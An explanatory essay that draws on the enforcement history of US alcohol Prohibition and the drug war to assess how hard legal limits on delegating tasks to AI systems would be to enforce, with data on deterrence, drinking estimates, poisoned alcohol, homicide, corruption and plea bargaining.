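# Alcohol Prohibition, the Drug War and the Enforcement of Limits on AI Delegation

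## Why common, private conduct is hard to police

Prohibition was the period from 1920 to 1933 when the United States Constitution banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks. The drug war is the campaign, fought hardest since the 1970s, against the production, sale and use of heroin, cocaine, cannabis and other drugs. Both required police to control diffuse private conduct, meaning conduct that very many people engage in privately and that leaves little for outsiders to see.

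Some people now want governments to limit AI delegation, which means giving an artificial intelligence (AI) system a task or decision that a person would otherwise handle. Such a limit would forbid delegating certain tasks or decisions, or require a person to handle or approve them. Much of the conduct it would cover is common and easy to hide, like drinking and drug use, so Prohibition and the drug war offer evidence about how governments could enforce the limit and what drawbacks enforcement would have.

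### Offences that nobody reports

A burglary victim has a reason to call the police and can tell them what is missing and roughly when it was taken. Many victims still do not call, but those who do alert the police to crimes that no officer had to go looking for. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, which draws on the US government's survey of crime victims, people reported 41 percent of burglaries and trespasses to the police, compared with 75 percent of motor vehicle thefts.

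Some offences have no complainant because everyone involved consents. In a sale of whisky in 1925 or of heroin today, both buyer and seller want the exchange, and either would be confessing to a crime by reporting it. The same would hold for an office worker who quietly let a chatbot settle a matter that the law reserved to a person.

In 1965 the sociologist Edwin Schur defined victimless crime as "the willing exchange, among adults, of strongly demanded but legally proscribed goods and services", a definition quoted in Frase's encyclopedia entry *Victimless Crime*. Schur reasoned, according to an EBSCO reference entry, that where nobody suffers a clear harm nobody complains, so police struggle to detect the offence and to gather evidence of who committed it. They have to look for offences and evidence themselves, and Frase lists the usual means: undercover agents, informers from criminal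 circles, wiretaps, hidden surveillance, and widespread searches of people, cars and houses.

In *Who Can Police the Police?*, an essay for The New York Review of Books, the law professor Herbert Packer (1966) argued that nearly all the spectacular American cases of unconstitutional searches, entrapment and electronic eavesdropping arose in pursuit of people whose crimes "do no visible injury and therefore evoke no complaints". He named the drug peddler, the prostitute and the numbers runner, who collects bets for an illegal lottery. He gave no count to support the claim. He thought the police were doing the job that legislatures had given them, and did not blame them.

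Three months later, the Supreme Court decided *Lewis v. United States* (1966), a plain example of the method. A federal narcotics agent telephoned a man he had never met, gave a false name and claimed a mutual friend. He then went to the man's home and bought five bags of marijuana for $50. Two weeks later he came back for six more. The defendant argued that entering a home by fraud and without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. The Court upheld the conviction. Chief Justice Warren wrote that forbidding this deception would come close to forbidding all undercover work. He quoted a comment on the Model Penal Code, a model statute for the states, that police can hardly ever get evidence in vice, liquor or narcotics cases without decoys.

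Undercover officers can end up helping to create the crimes they investigate. In *Hampton v. United States* (1976), a case included in the law review article *Breaking the Law to Enforce It* (2009), the defendant got heroin from someone working with the government and sold it to a government agent. According to the article, an officer's part in such dealings is not treated as a crime in law when police superiors have authorised it.

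Wiretap figures show the same dependence, though it has weakened. Federal and state judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Narcotics was the most serious offence under investigation in 51 percent of the applications, and homicide and assault together in about 6 percent. Ten years earlier, the total was 4,148 and the narcotics share was 79 percent. Wiretaps have also become less productive. Investigators encountered encryption on 525 wiretaps in 2025 and could not decipher it on 486 of them.

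Some consensual crimes draw more complaints than others. Mijares and Klinger, in the encyclopedia entry *Police: Policing Complainantless Crimes*, note that police often hear about street prostitution from residents, from women accosted on their way to work by customers, and from parents of runaways. Police seldom hear about call girls, who arrange meetings by telephone and work behind hotel doors. The participants consent in both trades, but bystanders can see only the street trade.

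The lack of a complainant also does not show that a law is bad. Frase sets out the objections of critics of the "victimless crime" idea, who point out that bribery, trade in stolen goods, possession of unregistered weapons and many breaches of health, safety and environmental rules also come to light mainly through officials or paid informers, yet hardly anyone proposes repealing those laws. In *Limits of the Criminal Sanction* (1968), Packer went on to suggest alternatives to criminal punishment for conduct of this type.

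### What a one percent risk means

A common way to reason about deterrence, to which the economist Gary Becker gave its modern form in 1968, compares what an offender gains with what he can expect to lose:

expected penalty = probability of punishment × size of punishment

Suppose that 10 million people break a law in a given year and the courts punish 100,000 of them. The average offender's risk of punishment is then 1 percent a year. If the punishment is equivalent to losing $5,000, the expected penalty is $50 a year, which many people would pay for something they enjoy or profit from. Someone who breaks the law once a week has about a 1 in 5,200 chance of being punished for each offense. Over ten years, if the risk stays the same and each year is independent of the last, the chance of being punished at least once is a little under 10 percent.

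Raising the yearly risk of punishment from 1 percent to 10 percent increases an offender's expected penalty to $500 a year and the chance of being punished at least once in ten years to about 65 percent. It also means punishing a million people a year. If each case takes 40 hours of police work and an officer works 1,700 hours a year, enforcing this one law would occupy about 23,500 officers full time, up from about 2,350. If one case in twenty goes to a two-day trial and a courtroom sits 200 days a year, these trials would fill 500 courtrooms instead of 50. If a quarter of those convicted serve a year in prison, prisons would hold 250,000 of them at any time instead of 25,000. The hours and shares are illustrative, but the workload would rise tenfold whatever their values, unless the law itself reduced the number of offenders or police found a way to catch them with less work.

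Traditional surveillance is no cheaper. Prosecutors filed reports on about 1,400 of the 2025 wiretaps counted by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, and those wiretaps had led to 5,633 arrests by the end of the year, or about four each. A wiretap cost $92,963 on average. At that rate, the extra 900,000 punishments would take some 225,000 wiretaps and about $21 billion, even if every arrest ended in a conviction. Police use wiretaps against traffickers, but nobody proposes using them on every customer, partly because it would cost so much.

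The same 100,000 punishments that produce a 1 percent risk among 10 million offenders produce a 10 percent risk among 1 million. A law that most people already obey is therefore far easier to enforce than one that millions ignore. If a campaign reduces the number of offenders, the risk for those who remain rises without any extra police, but that reduction is hard to achieve when the conduct is common.

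A legislature can also raise the penalty without changing the probability of being caught. In the formula, a $50,000 penalty with a 1 percent chance of being caught is equivalent to a $5,000 penalty with a 10 percent chance, and raising the penalty requires no additional arrests. But an offender who is sure he won't be caught has no reason to fear either penalty.

### Five effects of enforcement

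Critics of Prohibition and of the drug laws have attributed five effects to their enforcement: wider police powers, corruption, black markets, selective enforcement and loss of legitimacy. The lack of a complainant could plausibly contribute to each of these effects, but Frase reports most of these links as arguments made by people who wanted repeal. Historical evidence is needed to establish whether each link operated and how strongly.

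When no victim brings them evidence, police ask for wider powers to collect it themselves. These powers are new legal authority, or new tolerance from the courts, for searching, watching and deceiving people. Corruption means officials taking bribes not to enforce the law, whether the offender offers the bribe or the officer demands it. If an officer lets a bootlegger go for $100, no victim will ask what happened to the case, and neither side wants to report the bribe because it is itself an offence.

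A black market is the illegal trade that continues to supply a good after it is banned. Sellers stay in business because their customers want the good and will not inform on them. The price includes a risk premium, which compensates sellers for the danger of arrest, seizure and violence.

Selective enforcement means applying a general law mainly to some groups, usually those easiest to catch or least able to resist. Without complaints to direct them, police must choose where to look, and a street corner is easier to watch than a private house. Packer's essay described the result in the Black districts of American cities in the 1960s, where he thought much police work on gambling, prostitution and narcotics was meant to harass people rather than bring them to court.

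Legitimacy is the public's belief that a law and those who enforce it deserve to be obeyed. People who see no victim in what they do and encounter the law mainly through informers and searches may lose some of that belief, and then help the police less with other crimes.

### The laws from 1914 to 1988

Federal drug control began as a tax. The Harrison Act of 1914 required anyone who imported, made, sold or dispensed opium or coca products to register with the government, pay a small tax and keep records. Doctors could still prescribe the drugs in the course of their practice, but the Treasury, with support from the Supreme Court in 1919, decided that this exception did not cover prescriptions that merely kept an addict supplied. This interpretation turned the tax law into a ban on most non-medical supply.

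Alcohol, by contrast, was banned by constitutional amendment. The states completed ratification of the Eighteenth Amendment in January 1919, and a year later it became illegal to make, sell, transport, import or export intoxicating liquor for drinking. In the Volstead Act, Congress set the threshold for an intoxicating drink at 0.5 percent alcohol and exempted medicinal and sacramental use. Drinking stayed legal, and people could keep liquor at home from before the ban and serve it to guests. National Prohibition was in this sense supplier-side enforcement, directed at those who make and sell a banned thing, as opposed to user-side enforcement against those who buy, hold or use it. The Twenty-first Amendment ended national Prohibition in December 1933 and left alcohol regulation largely to the states.

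Drug law moved the other way. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 replaced the old tax statutes with direct prohibition and control. It sorted drugs into five schedules by medical use and potential for abuse, and it made unauthorised possession a federal crime alongside manufacture and sale. In 1986 Congress set minimum sentences of five and ten years for dealing in specified weights of drugs, and in 1988 it extended a five-year minimum to some cases of simple possession. In terms of the formula, the laws of the 1980s mainly increased the size of the punishment.

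### Why some want to limit AI delegation

A drinker's family might suffer from his drinking, and an addict might die, but the argument for limiting AI delegation depends less on harm in any single case than on what happens when nearly everyone delegates. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, both reasons weaken. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens than one that lives on taxes from their wages. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose business to firms that give it up, so even managers who dislike the trend come under pressure to follow it. The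 firms that gain from the trend can spend their profits on shaping law and opinion in its favour. People could lose their influence step by step, perhaps irreversibly, without any AI system having tried to seize power.

This forecast is based on incentives. Kulveit and colleagues cite few long-run figures. One of them, labour's share of US national income, has stayed near 60 percent for over a century and would have to fall a long way for their argument to hold. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

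Proposed rules range from requiring human approval of particular decisions to controlling the chips that run AI. Some would be hard to enforce, for reasons implied by the argument for having them. If the harm comes from the sum of millions of delegated tasks, no one task produces a victim who could report it, and the competition that drives firms to delegate would also reward those that did so in secret. The comparison with alcohol and drugs is weaker when a delegated decision affects someone else. A job applicant rejected by a machine in breach of the rules could complain if she found out, and so could a rival firm that still paid people to read applications.

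## How much people drank under Prohibition and who supplied them

Before 1920 the federal government taxed alcohol, so its tax records give a fair picture of how much Americans drank. Bootleggers paid no tax, so researchers have had to estimate drinking during Prohibition from proxies, statistics that tend to rise and fall with it.

### What the proxies measure

Most researchers have estimated drinking under Prohibition from deaths from cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that heavy drinking can cause. Dills, Jacobson and Miron explain the main weakness of this measure in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (2005). Deaths fall almost at once when heavy drinkers stop, because their livers partly recover, but can take years or decades to rise when people start drinking more. Cirrhosis deaths can therefore fail to reflect a return to heavy drinking in the mid-1920s and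 understate how much people drank in the later years of Prohibition.

Deaths that doctors attributed to alcoholism respond faster to changes in drinking, but they depend on what people drank as well as how much. If bootleg liquor was stronger than legal liquor or contained poison, the same amount of drinking would have killed more people.

Arrests for drunkenness also respond quickly to changes in drinking, and before 1920 they followed consumption closely. Dills and colleagues had two sets of city arrest figures, one from a group that supported Prohibition and one from a group that opposed it, and their correlations with national consumption were 0.89 and 0.95. But arrests also depend on policing. Officers who wanted to show that Prohibition had ended drinking could ignore drunks, and departments could start recording drunkenness arrests as liquor violations. People who drank at home were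 also harder to arrest than people who drank in saloons.

### Why the estimates differ

*Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) combines statistics on mortality, mental health and crime to estimate how much people drank. By its estimates, drinking fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then rose to 60 or 70 percent over the next several years. It stayed at almost that level just after repeal and returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level in the following decade.

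Eight years later, Miron (1999) concluded in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and might have increased it. Both results can be true because they use different baselines. The earlier one compares drinking under Prohibition with drinking before it, and the later one with what people would have drunk in the same years without the ban. Suppose drinking stood at 100 before the war, and taxes, the war and changing habits would have lowered it to 65 by 1925 without Prohibition. If people actually drank 65 in 1925, drinking had fallen by 35 percent, but Prohibition had caused none of the fall.

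The estimated effect on arrests depends heavily on this choice. Drunkenness arrests began to fall after 1912 and reached their lowest point in 1920. They then rose for several years and levelled off in 1923 at 36 to 52 percent below their pre-1918 average. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that Prohibition caused a large and lasting drop. Dills and colleagues adjusted for each city's own trend, state dry laws, wartime restrictions, the tax on spirits, incomes and the share of young people in the population. They found that Prohibition reduced arrests by roughly 20 to 30 percent in 1920–22 and had about zero effect in 1923–25.

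Such adjustments assume that the earlier decline would have continued without a national ban. That is hard to know, because the movement behind Prohibition had also won state dry laws and helped turn opinion against drinking before 1920. Evidence from abroad gives the assumption some support. Mark Thornton, in a 1991 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, points out that deaths from alcoholism and cirrhosis also fell in Denmark, Ireland and Great Britain during the First World War. They kept falling there in the 1920s without prohibition, while American rates were flat or rising.

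Miron offered three possible reasons for a small effect. Demand for alcohol might have had a low price elasticity, meaning that people bought almost as much when the price rose. Forbidding alcohol might have made drinking more attractive. Or prices might not have risen much, since bootleggers escaped taxes and regulation. Miron thought that existing data gave some support to the third reason, but *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) cites estimates that prices were at least five times higher under Prohibition.

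Cirrhosis deaths suggest that Prohibition had a moderate effect on drinking. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills and Miron (2004) found that national Prohibition reduced these deaths by about 10 to 20 percent, and that state dry laws had done very little to reduce them.

The strongest evidence for a large effect comes from the years after repeal, when tax records resumed. In a 2006 article, reprinted by Skeptic as *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, the historian Jack Blocker puts consumption after repeal at 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol per person a year, less than half the level before Prohibition. Consumption did not pass its old peak until the early 1970s. Jacks and colleagues put consumption in 1934 at 37 percent of its 1910 peak. Blocker argues that Prohibition taught many Americans to drink little or nothing, and notes that 42 percent of people polled in 1939 said they did not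 drink.

These figures probably exaggerate Prohibition's effect. Comparing with a peak year makes later drinking look unusually low, tax records omit whatever bootleggers were still selling in 1934, and people had less money in the Depression. But Jacks and colleagues note that cigarette consumption per person fell only about 15 percent between 1929 and 1933, which suggests that poverty alone does not explain such a large drop in drinking. The proxies all show a sharp early fall and a partial recovery. Drinking in the late 1920s was very likely below its pre-war level, but nobody has settled how much of that gap Prohibition caused.

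### Where the liquor came from

Prohibition nearly destroyed the legal alcohol industry. The country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later, according to Blocker's article in Skeptic. The number of distilleries fell by 85 percent, and most of those left made little except industrial alcohol. The number of wineries fell from 318 to 27. Other suppliers took over part of the trade.

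Smuggling is the best-known source. *Are underground markets really more violent?* (Owens, 2009) quotes Canadian customs records showing that 665,000 gallons of whisky left for the United States in 1925 and 1.2 million in 1928. Even the higher figure is less than 1 percent of the 147 million gallons of taxed spirits that Americans bought in 1913, so recorded Canadian whisky alone could not have supplied the country. The true total was larger, because smugglers also used other routes and avoided customs clerks where they could.

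Industrial alcohol was a much bigger source. Factories could legally use it to make paints, solvents and other products. Criminal groups stole it and paid chemists to remove the additives that made it undrinkable. Stolen and redistilled industrial alcohol became the country's main source of liquor, according to the science writer Deborah Blum, quoted in Snopes' *Did the U.S. Government Purposely Poison 10,000 Americans During Prohibition?* (2017).

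Many people made their own alcohol by brewing beer at home, turning legal near beer back into real beer, or distilling spirits known as moonshine. Grape growers found that the Volstead Act had not banned grape concentrate, a sugary pulp that buyers could mix with water and ferment into wine. Blocker credits these small producers with giving wine its first noticeable share of American drinking.

Doctors and clergy supplied alcohol legally. The American Medical Association had opposed the use of alcohol as a treatment before Prohibition, yet Thornton's Cato Institute paper reports that, despite strict new regulations, physicians and hospitals doubled their sales of alcoholic liquor between 1923 and 1931, and sales of nearly pure medicinal alcohol rose by 400 percent. The figures do not separate patients from people who simply wanted a drink, and the police also had trouble telling them apart.

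Prohibition's exemptions depended on why alcohol was bought, which inspectors could not tell from the liquor itself. Whisky prescribed for a cough was the same as whisky for a party, so an inspector could check only the paperwork. The ban had also pushed the bootleg price far above the legal price, and anyone with a permit could buy at one and sell at the other. This made it profitable to forge permits and bribe permit officials. The government could not simply abolish the exemptions, because hospitals, churches and manufacturers had legitimate uses for alcohol.

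### The shift from beer to spirits

Beer had overtaken whisky as the country's main alcoholic drink by 1890. Under Prohibition, beer consumption collapsed and spirits regained much of their former share. Thornton explains this with the "iron law of prohibition", a phrase he credits to Richard Cowan, which holds that stricter enforcement makes the banned substance more potent.

An illegal seller spends much of his money on avoiding detection, and this cost depends mostly on bulk. If hiding and moving a gallon of any drink adds $2 to the seller's costs, the ban adds $40 to the cost of supplying a gallon of pure alcohol as beer, because it takes twenty gallons of beer at 5 percent alcohol. Supplying the same amount as whisky at 50 percent takes two gallons, so the ban adds only $4. Beer becomes more expensive relative to whisky, and drinkers who mainly want the alcohol switch to whisky.

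The economist Irving Fisher, a leading supporter of Prohibition, collected retail prices to show that the ban was working. He found that the price of beer had risen by more than 700 percent, but the price of spirits by only 270 percent. Thornton concludes that Americans drank more spirits than before Prohibition, but Blocker writes that consumption of spirits never returned to its earlier level. On either account, spirits made up a larger share of the alcohol that people drank.

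The evidence fits a narrower claim than the iron law, because it compares a legal market with an illegal one and does not show potency rising as enforcement became stricter. The argument also applies best to liquor that someone has to transport. A family that brewed beer in its cellar had little reason to switch to spirits. Buyers of strong liquor could also dilute it with water or ginger ale. The iron law's reasoning is also a common explanation for the spread of fentanyl, an opioid much stronger than heroin.

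### Poisoned alcohol and infant deaths

The government used denaturing to separate exempt alcohol from drinking alcohol, adding chemicals that made it unfit to drink. Congress introduced the practice in 1906 so that manufacturers could avoid the tax on spirits. The usual additive was methyl alcohol, also called wood alcohol or methanol, which can blind or kill. When bootleggers learned to purify denatured alcohol, the Treasury made the formulas more dangerous. By mid-1927 they could include benzene, mercury salts and up to 10 percent methyl alcohol, which distilling hardly removes.

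Officials knew that people would drink the poisoned industrial alcohol. Charles Norris, New York City's chief medical examiner, held the government morally responsible for the deaths. Wayne Wheeler of the Anti-Saloon League, the main lobby for Prohibition, replied that anyone who drank industrial alcohol was "a deliberate suicide", a remark quoted in National Geographic's *Americans knew their booze was poisoned—and drank it anyway*. Snopes found no evidence that the government intended to kill drinkers. Norris admitted that nobody knew a practical way to make alcohol undrinkable but still useful to industry without poisoning it.

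The commonly cited death tolls are much less certain than they look. The most common is 10,000 deaths by 1933. Snopes traced it to a 2010 Slate article by Blum, which attributed it to "some estimates" without naming any. Blum's book gives at least 1,600 deaths a year from the federal additives. That would come to about 11,000 over the seven years from 1927 to 1933, so the two figures may have the same origin. Norris claimed 11,700 deaths from poisoned liquor in 1927 alone. Thornton repeats another writer's figures of 1,064 deaths in 1920 and 4,154 in 1925.

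These numbers cannot all measure the same thing. The 1925 figure predates the strongest formulas, and some of the poison did not come from denatured alcohol. Just before national Prohibition began, about 100 people in New England died from whisky made with stolen wood alcohol, according to the Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *Prohibition in the United States*. A count of everyone killed by bad liquor therefore includes deaths that federal policy did not cause.

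Jacks and colleagues studied repeal instead, comparing deaths from 1933 to 1936 in cities that allowed alcohol sales again with deaths in cities that were still dry. In the cities that allowed sales, deaths from accidents not involving cars fell by 11.6 percent, which they convert into 3,277 fewer urban deaths a year. They attribute the fall mainly to safer liquor. This is the most transparent estimate available, but it is indirect, because city records did not list poisonings separately and the category also includes falls, snake bites and lightning. When the economists allowed for anything that affected a whole state in a given year, the result was similar in size but no longer quite statistically significant.

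Repeal seems to have caused deaths as well. In earlier work, the same economists found that infant deaths rose by 2.40 per 1,000 births in counties that allowed alcohol sales again, and by 2.82 in dry counties that bordered wet ones, where people could cross the border to buy a drink. Naked Capitalism's *Legalise It*, a summary of this research, puts the total at 4,493 extra infant deaths a year and gives heavier drinking during pregnancy as a possible cause. Jacks and colleagues conclude that repeal's immediate effect on public health was probably negative. Protecting infants would then be one of Prohibition's larger benefits, though its supporters and opponents rarely mentioned it at the time.

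### Prohibition and homicide

The national homicide rate appears to rise from about 6 per 100,000 people before Prohibition to nearly 10 in 1933, then fall after repeal. Thornton presents this as clear evidence that Prohibition caused murders. The figures come from the death register, annual mortality statistics that covered only ten states in 1900 and did not cover the whole country until 1933. States added to the register just before Prohibition had especially high murder rates.

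Additions like these can raise the average even when the number of murders stays the same. Suppose two states have equal populations and steady murder rates of 4 and 12 per 100,000. If the register covers only the first state, the reported national rate is 4, and it rises to 8 when the second state joins. In 1995 Douglas Eckberg estimated the missing states' rates for the earlier years, and the sharp rise in murders disappeared from the corrected series.

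Owens avoided the problem by following individual states from 1900 to 1936 and comparing their murder rates with and without dry laws. In the raw data, murder rates were 41 percent higher with dry laws. The gap shrank as she adjusted for lasting differences between states, urban growth and other population changes. Once she also adjusted for nationwide changes from year to year, it was under 1 percent. The margin of error includes a rise or fall of about 10 percent. The method cannot isolate the effect of national Prohibition, which began in every state at once, so the result mainly reflects state laws.

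Other studies that avoid the faulty series do not all agree. Owens reports that Jensen (2000) used the corrected national homicide rate and still found a higher rate when more states were dry. Jacks and colleagues found no clear change in homicide when cities allowed alcohol sales again after 1933.

A small overall effect on homicide could be the sum of two large, opposing effects. Illegal sellers cannot sue each other, so some settle disputes by force, while less drinking means fewer drunken fights. In a summary of her research, *Evidence from Prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market* (LSE, 2014), Owens argues that these effects roughly cancelled out. The ages of the victims support her argument. Gang violence tends to kill people in their twenties, while drunken violence kills people across a wider range of ages, and Owens (2014) found that homicide shifted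 towards victims in their twenties as dry laws spread. The shift was mainly in northern, urban states with many immigrants.

In *Murder and the Black Market*, Livingston tried to measure the two effects separately in large American cities, using drunkenness arrests as a proxy for the size of the alcohol market. Every 1,000 arrests per 100,000 residents went with about 1.1 murders per 100,000 when alcohol was legal and about 1.7 under full prohibition. By this estimate, prohibition had to reduce a city's drunkenness arrests by a third before its murder rate would fall.

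Between 1914 and 1925, Boston's arrests fell by 41 percent and its murder rate fell from 3.8 to 3.3 per 100,000, while Chicago's arrests rose by 37 percent and its murder rate rose from 10 to 15.1. Two cities are too few to prove much, and the arrest figures have the weakness described earlier. If drinkers moved indoors and police caught fewer of them, murders per arrest would rise even if the liquor trade had become no more violent.

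## Corruption, crowded courts and lost support under Prohibition

When Congress passed the Volstead Act in 1919, few people foresaw how hard it would be to enforce. Ten years later Congress funded an inquiry into what had gone wrong. The National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) described corrupt officials, overloaded courts and a public that in many cities would not cooperate, but it still opposed repeal.

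### The Wickersham Commission

People usually call this body the Wickersham Commission, after its chairman, the former attorney general George Wickersham. President Herbert Hoover's *Message to the Congress Transmitting Report of the National Commission* (1931) lists the other ten members: Newton Baker, a former secretary of war; three federal judges; a former chief justice of Washington State; Roscoe Pound, the dean of Harvard Law School; Ada Comstock, the president of Radcliffe College; Henry Anderson of Virginia; Monte Lemann of New Orleans; and Frank Loesch of Chicago.

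The commission could not compel anyone to testify, though nobody it asked refused to make a statement. Its investigators studied the enforcement agencies in detail, and it also had government surveys of nearly every state and letters from governors, judges, police chiefs and employers. The evidence was much better on the agencies than on the country at large. Lemann wrote in *Separate Report of Monte M. Lemann* that the commission had few provable facts outside the enforcement system and relied mostly on the judgment of well-placed observers.

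Every member except Lemann signed the Wickersham Commission's *Conclusions and Recommendations*. The ten opposed repeal, the return of the saloon and the legalisation of beer and light wine, and they asked for more agents and money. They also concluded that there was "yet no adequate observance or enforcement". Members' separate statements showed how little they agreed on. According to the editors of Hoover's message, two members wanted outright repeal, five wanted to revise the Eighteenth Amendment to allow some sales, and four wanted to give Prohibition a further trial. Time called the report "one colossal job of weaseling". The White House had released the conclusions a day before the full text, so the public first heard that the commission opposed repeal.

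### Bribery in the Prohibition Bureau

The Prohibition Bureau, the federal agency that enforced the Volstead Act, began as a unit of the tax service, became a separate Treasury bureau in 1927 and moved to the Justice Department in 1930. *The Bureau of Prohibition Act, 1927*, a chapter of the Wickersham Commission's report, records 17,972 appointments to the Prohibition service and 1,604 dismissals for cause up to June 1930, or about 9 dismissals for every 100 appointments. The causes included bribery, extortion, theft, forgery, perjury and violations of the Prohibition law.

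The commission warned that this figure understated the problem. It covers only misconduct that was discovered and then either admitted or proved, and it leaves out the Customs Service, the Coast Guard and every local police force. But some of the dismissals had nothing to do with bribery. The Wickersham Commission reported that courts convicted 148 of the service's officers and employees of crimes between January 1920 and March 1926, and a few of those crimes were drunkenness and disorderly conduct. Without similar figures for other agencies, it is hard to tell how unusual 9 percent was.

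The federal force seems to have become more honest over time. Dismissals equalled 8.5 percent of year-end staff in fiscal 1921, 4.9 percent in 1927 and 1.9 percent in 1930. In 1927 Congress placed the agents under civil service rules, which required them to pass an examination, and 59 percent of the existing staff who took it failed. Fewer dismissals could also mean that superiors were looking less hard for misconduct, but the Wickersham Commission found that federal prosecutors and judges had come to trust the agents more.

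Few agents stayed long enough to learn the work. Turnover in the enforcement branch averaged 40 percent a year from 1920 to 1930 and peaked at 96 percent in 1921. The agents' superiors changed nearly as often, with 184 men passing through the 48 posts of state director between 1921 and 1925. The service gave no special training even to its key men until 1927, when it introduced a two-week course.

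Low pay made bribes tempting. In July 1920, 839 of the 943 agents earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year. An agent earning $1,800 could have raised his income by two thirds if he took $100 a month to stay away from one warehouse. Bootleggers could easily afford such sums. The commission's chapter *Enforcement* describes smuggling organisations that made money even if they landed only one boatload in five. Agents who expected to leave within a year or two also had less of a career to lose.

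Patronage, the practice of giving public jobs to political supporters, made this worse. Until 1927 politicians could place agents in the service without an examination, and some of these politicians then interfered in cases. According to the Wickersham Commission, people under investigation often turned to local politicians, who pressed officials to delay or drop the case.

The gap between legal and bootleg prices made permits valuable, and an official who took a bribe could justify on paper either granting or refusing one. Honest officials had trouble using permits to control offenders. Breweries with permits could make real beer as long as they removed the alcohol before selling it, and inspectors could enter at any time. Revoking a brewery's permit for cheating could make cheating easier, because inspectors then needed a search warrant and could seldom get the evidence for one without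 going inside.

Much of the corruption was local. The Wickersham Commission cited conspiracy prosecutions that involved the police, prosecutors and administrators of whole communities. Prosecutors indicted 219 people in one case and 156 in another. The commission also cited gangs that paid regular tribute to political organisations. It acknowledged that liquor regulation had been corrupt before Prohibition and that corruption often increases after wars. It judged the corruption of the 1920s more extensive, but had no count from the earlier period for comparison.

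### Guilty pleas and small fines

Before Prohibition, federal courts dealt mainly with large cases. The Wickersham Commission reported that federal liquor prosecutions multiplied by seven in the first five years of Prohibition. According to Lemann's figures, the courts closed 52,706 liquor cases against 72,673 defendants in the year to June 1930. They convicted 54,085 defendants, of whom 48,577 (about 90%) had pleaded guilty.

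Prosecutors in crowded districts obtained many of these pleas by bargaining. A defendant admitted a minor offence and received a light penalty, and the prosecutor avoided a trial. The courts could not have tried everyone who pleaded guilty. At one day per trial and 200 court days a year, those trials would have filled about 240 courtrooms. This gave defendants as a group a strong bargaining position, although any one of them could lose by insisting on a trial.

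Congress tried to strengthen deterrence in 1929 by raising the maximum penalty for illegally making or selling liquor. For a first offence, the maximum rose from a $1,000 fine or six months in prison to a $10,000 fine, five years in prison, or both. The courts could not handle more cases than before, so prosecutors charged most defendants with minor offences, which also made plea bargaining easier. Across the country, 41.4 percent of liquor convictions in the year to June 1930 led to a prison or jail sentence, but in three congested urban districts the shares were only 6.3, 5.0 and 3.9 percent.

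Organised sellers treated these penalties as a cost of doing business. *Enforcement* describes operators of illegal distilleries who budgeted for raids, paid their workers' lawyers and fines, supported the families of those who went to prison and rehired them on release. A hypothetical distillery that cleared $1,000 a week before the cost of raids would make $52,000 a year. If agents raided it twice a year, each time destroying $4,000 of equipment and bringing two workers fines of $250 each, the owner would lose $9,000. That works like a tax of about 17 percent, and the owner could pass part of it on to customers as a risk premium.

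Bargaining also made the penalty predictable, which helped large sellers most. A raid destroyed the whole livelihood of a man with only one still, but a company with twenty could replace what it lost. The owners of these companies were seldom near the stills, so agents caught the people who distilled, drove and sold, and the owners hired others.

State courts could be even more lenient. A study of St. Louis found 670 liquor prosecutions in 1926, in which 476 defendants pleaded guilty and another 10 were convicted at trial. The courts carried out only 30 of the sentences. They suspended 93 percent of the fines they imposed and sent four people to jail, none for more than 60 days.

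Lemann pointed out that liquor defendants pleaded guilty no more often than defendants in other federal criminal cases. Pleas were also just as common in some districts where jail sentences were frequent and substantial, so the number of pleas does not show that courts were lenient. The low imprisonment rates in the three congested districts are better evidence of leniency, but those districts were not typical. Nationally, the share of convictions that led to jail rose from 28.5 percent in 1928 to 41.4 percent in 1930, and the average jail sentence rose from 121 days to 228.

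Longer sentences filled the federal prisons, where the number of prisoners serving more than a year rose from at most 5,268 in June 1921 to 14,115 in June 1930. Liquor offenders made up over a third of the inmates in the five main federal institutions, more than any other group. The Wickersham Commission also reported that the large number of small cases delayed civil lawsuits and caused the federal courts to lose much of the respect they had enjoyed. Prosecutors increasingly seized equipment and sought padlock injunctions, which are court orders closing premises where someone has sold liquor. They closed many speakeasies, or illegal bars, but new ones opened just as fast.

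### Who was punished

The Wickersham Commission attributed unequal enforcement mainly to some targets being easier for agents to reach than others. Working men drank the most beer, and agents could stop its sale and close open drinking places far more easily than they could stop rich people from drinking in their homes and clubs. A speakeasy was easier to padlock than a large hotel, where influential people had money at stake, and a small offender was easier to catch than an organised one. Searches of homes fell more heavily on people of moderate means. The commission concluded that the law could seem aimed at insignificant people while the wealthy escaped.

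This selective enforcement can happen without prejudiced officers. In the early years, agents cared more about making many arrests than about building important cases, so they went after the easiest targets. The Wickersham Commission (1930) argued from common sense and testimony, however, and did not count arrests by income. It had more direct evidence of drinking among the rich. An excerpt from its report describes wealthy people, businessmen and professionals drinking in large numbers in "quite frank disregard" of national policy.

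The wealthy could also buy purer liquor, so the risk of poisoning fell mainly on the poor. Workers resented employers who drank while praising Prohibition for keeping their staff sober.

*Racism Runs Dry*, Garb's (2017) review of *The War on Alcohol* (2016) by the historian Lisa McGirr, reports that McGirr cites several studies that found much more police action against working-class households than against well-off ones. Poor white people, Mexican immigrants and African Americans went to jail for bootlegging while richer customers drank at the Cotton Club in New York. Small rural bootleggers spent years in federal prison, while large commercial producers kept their profits.

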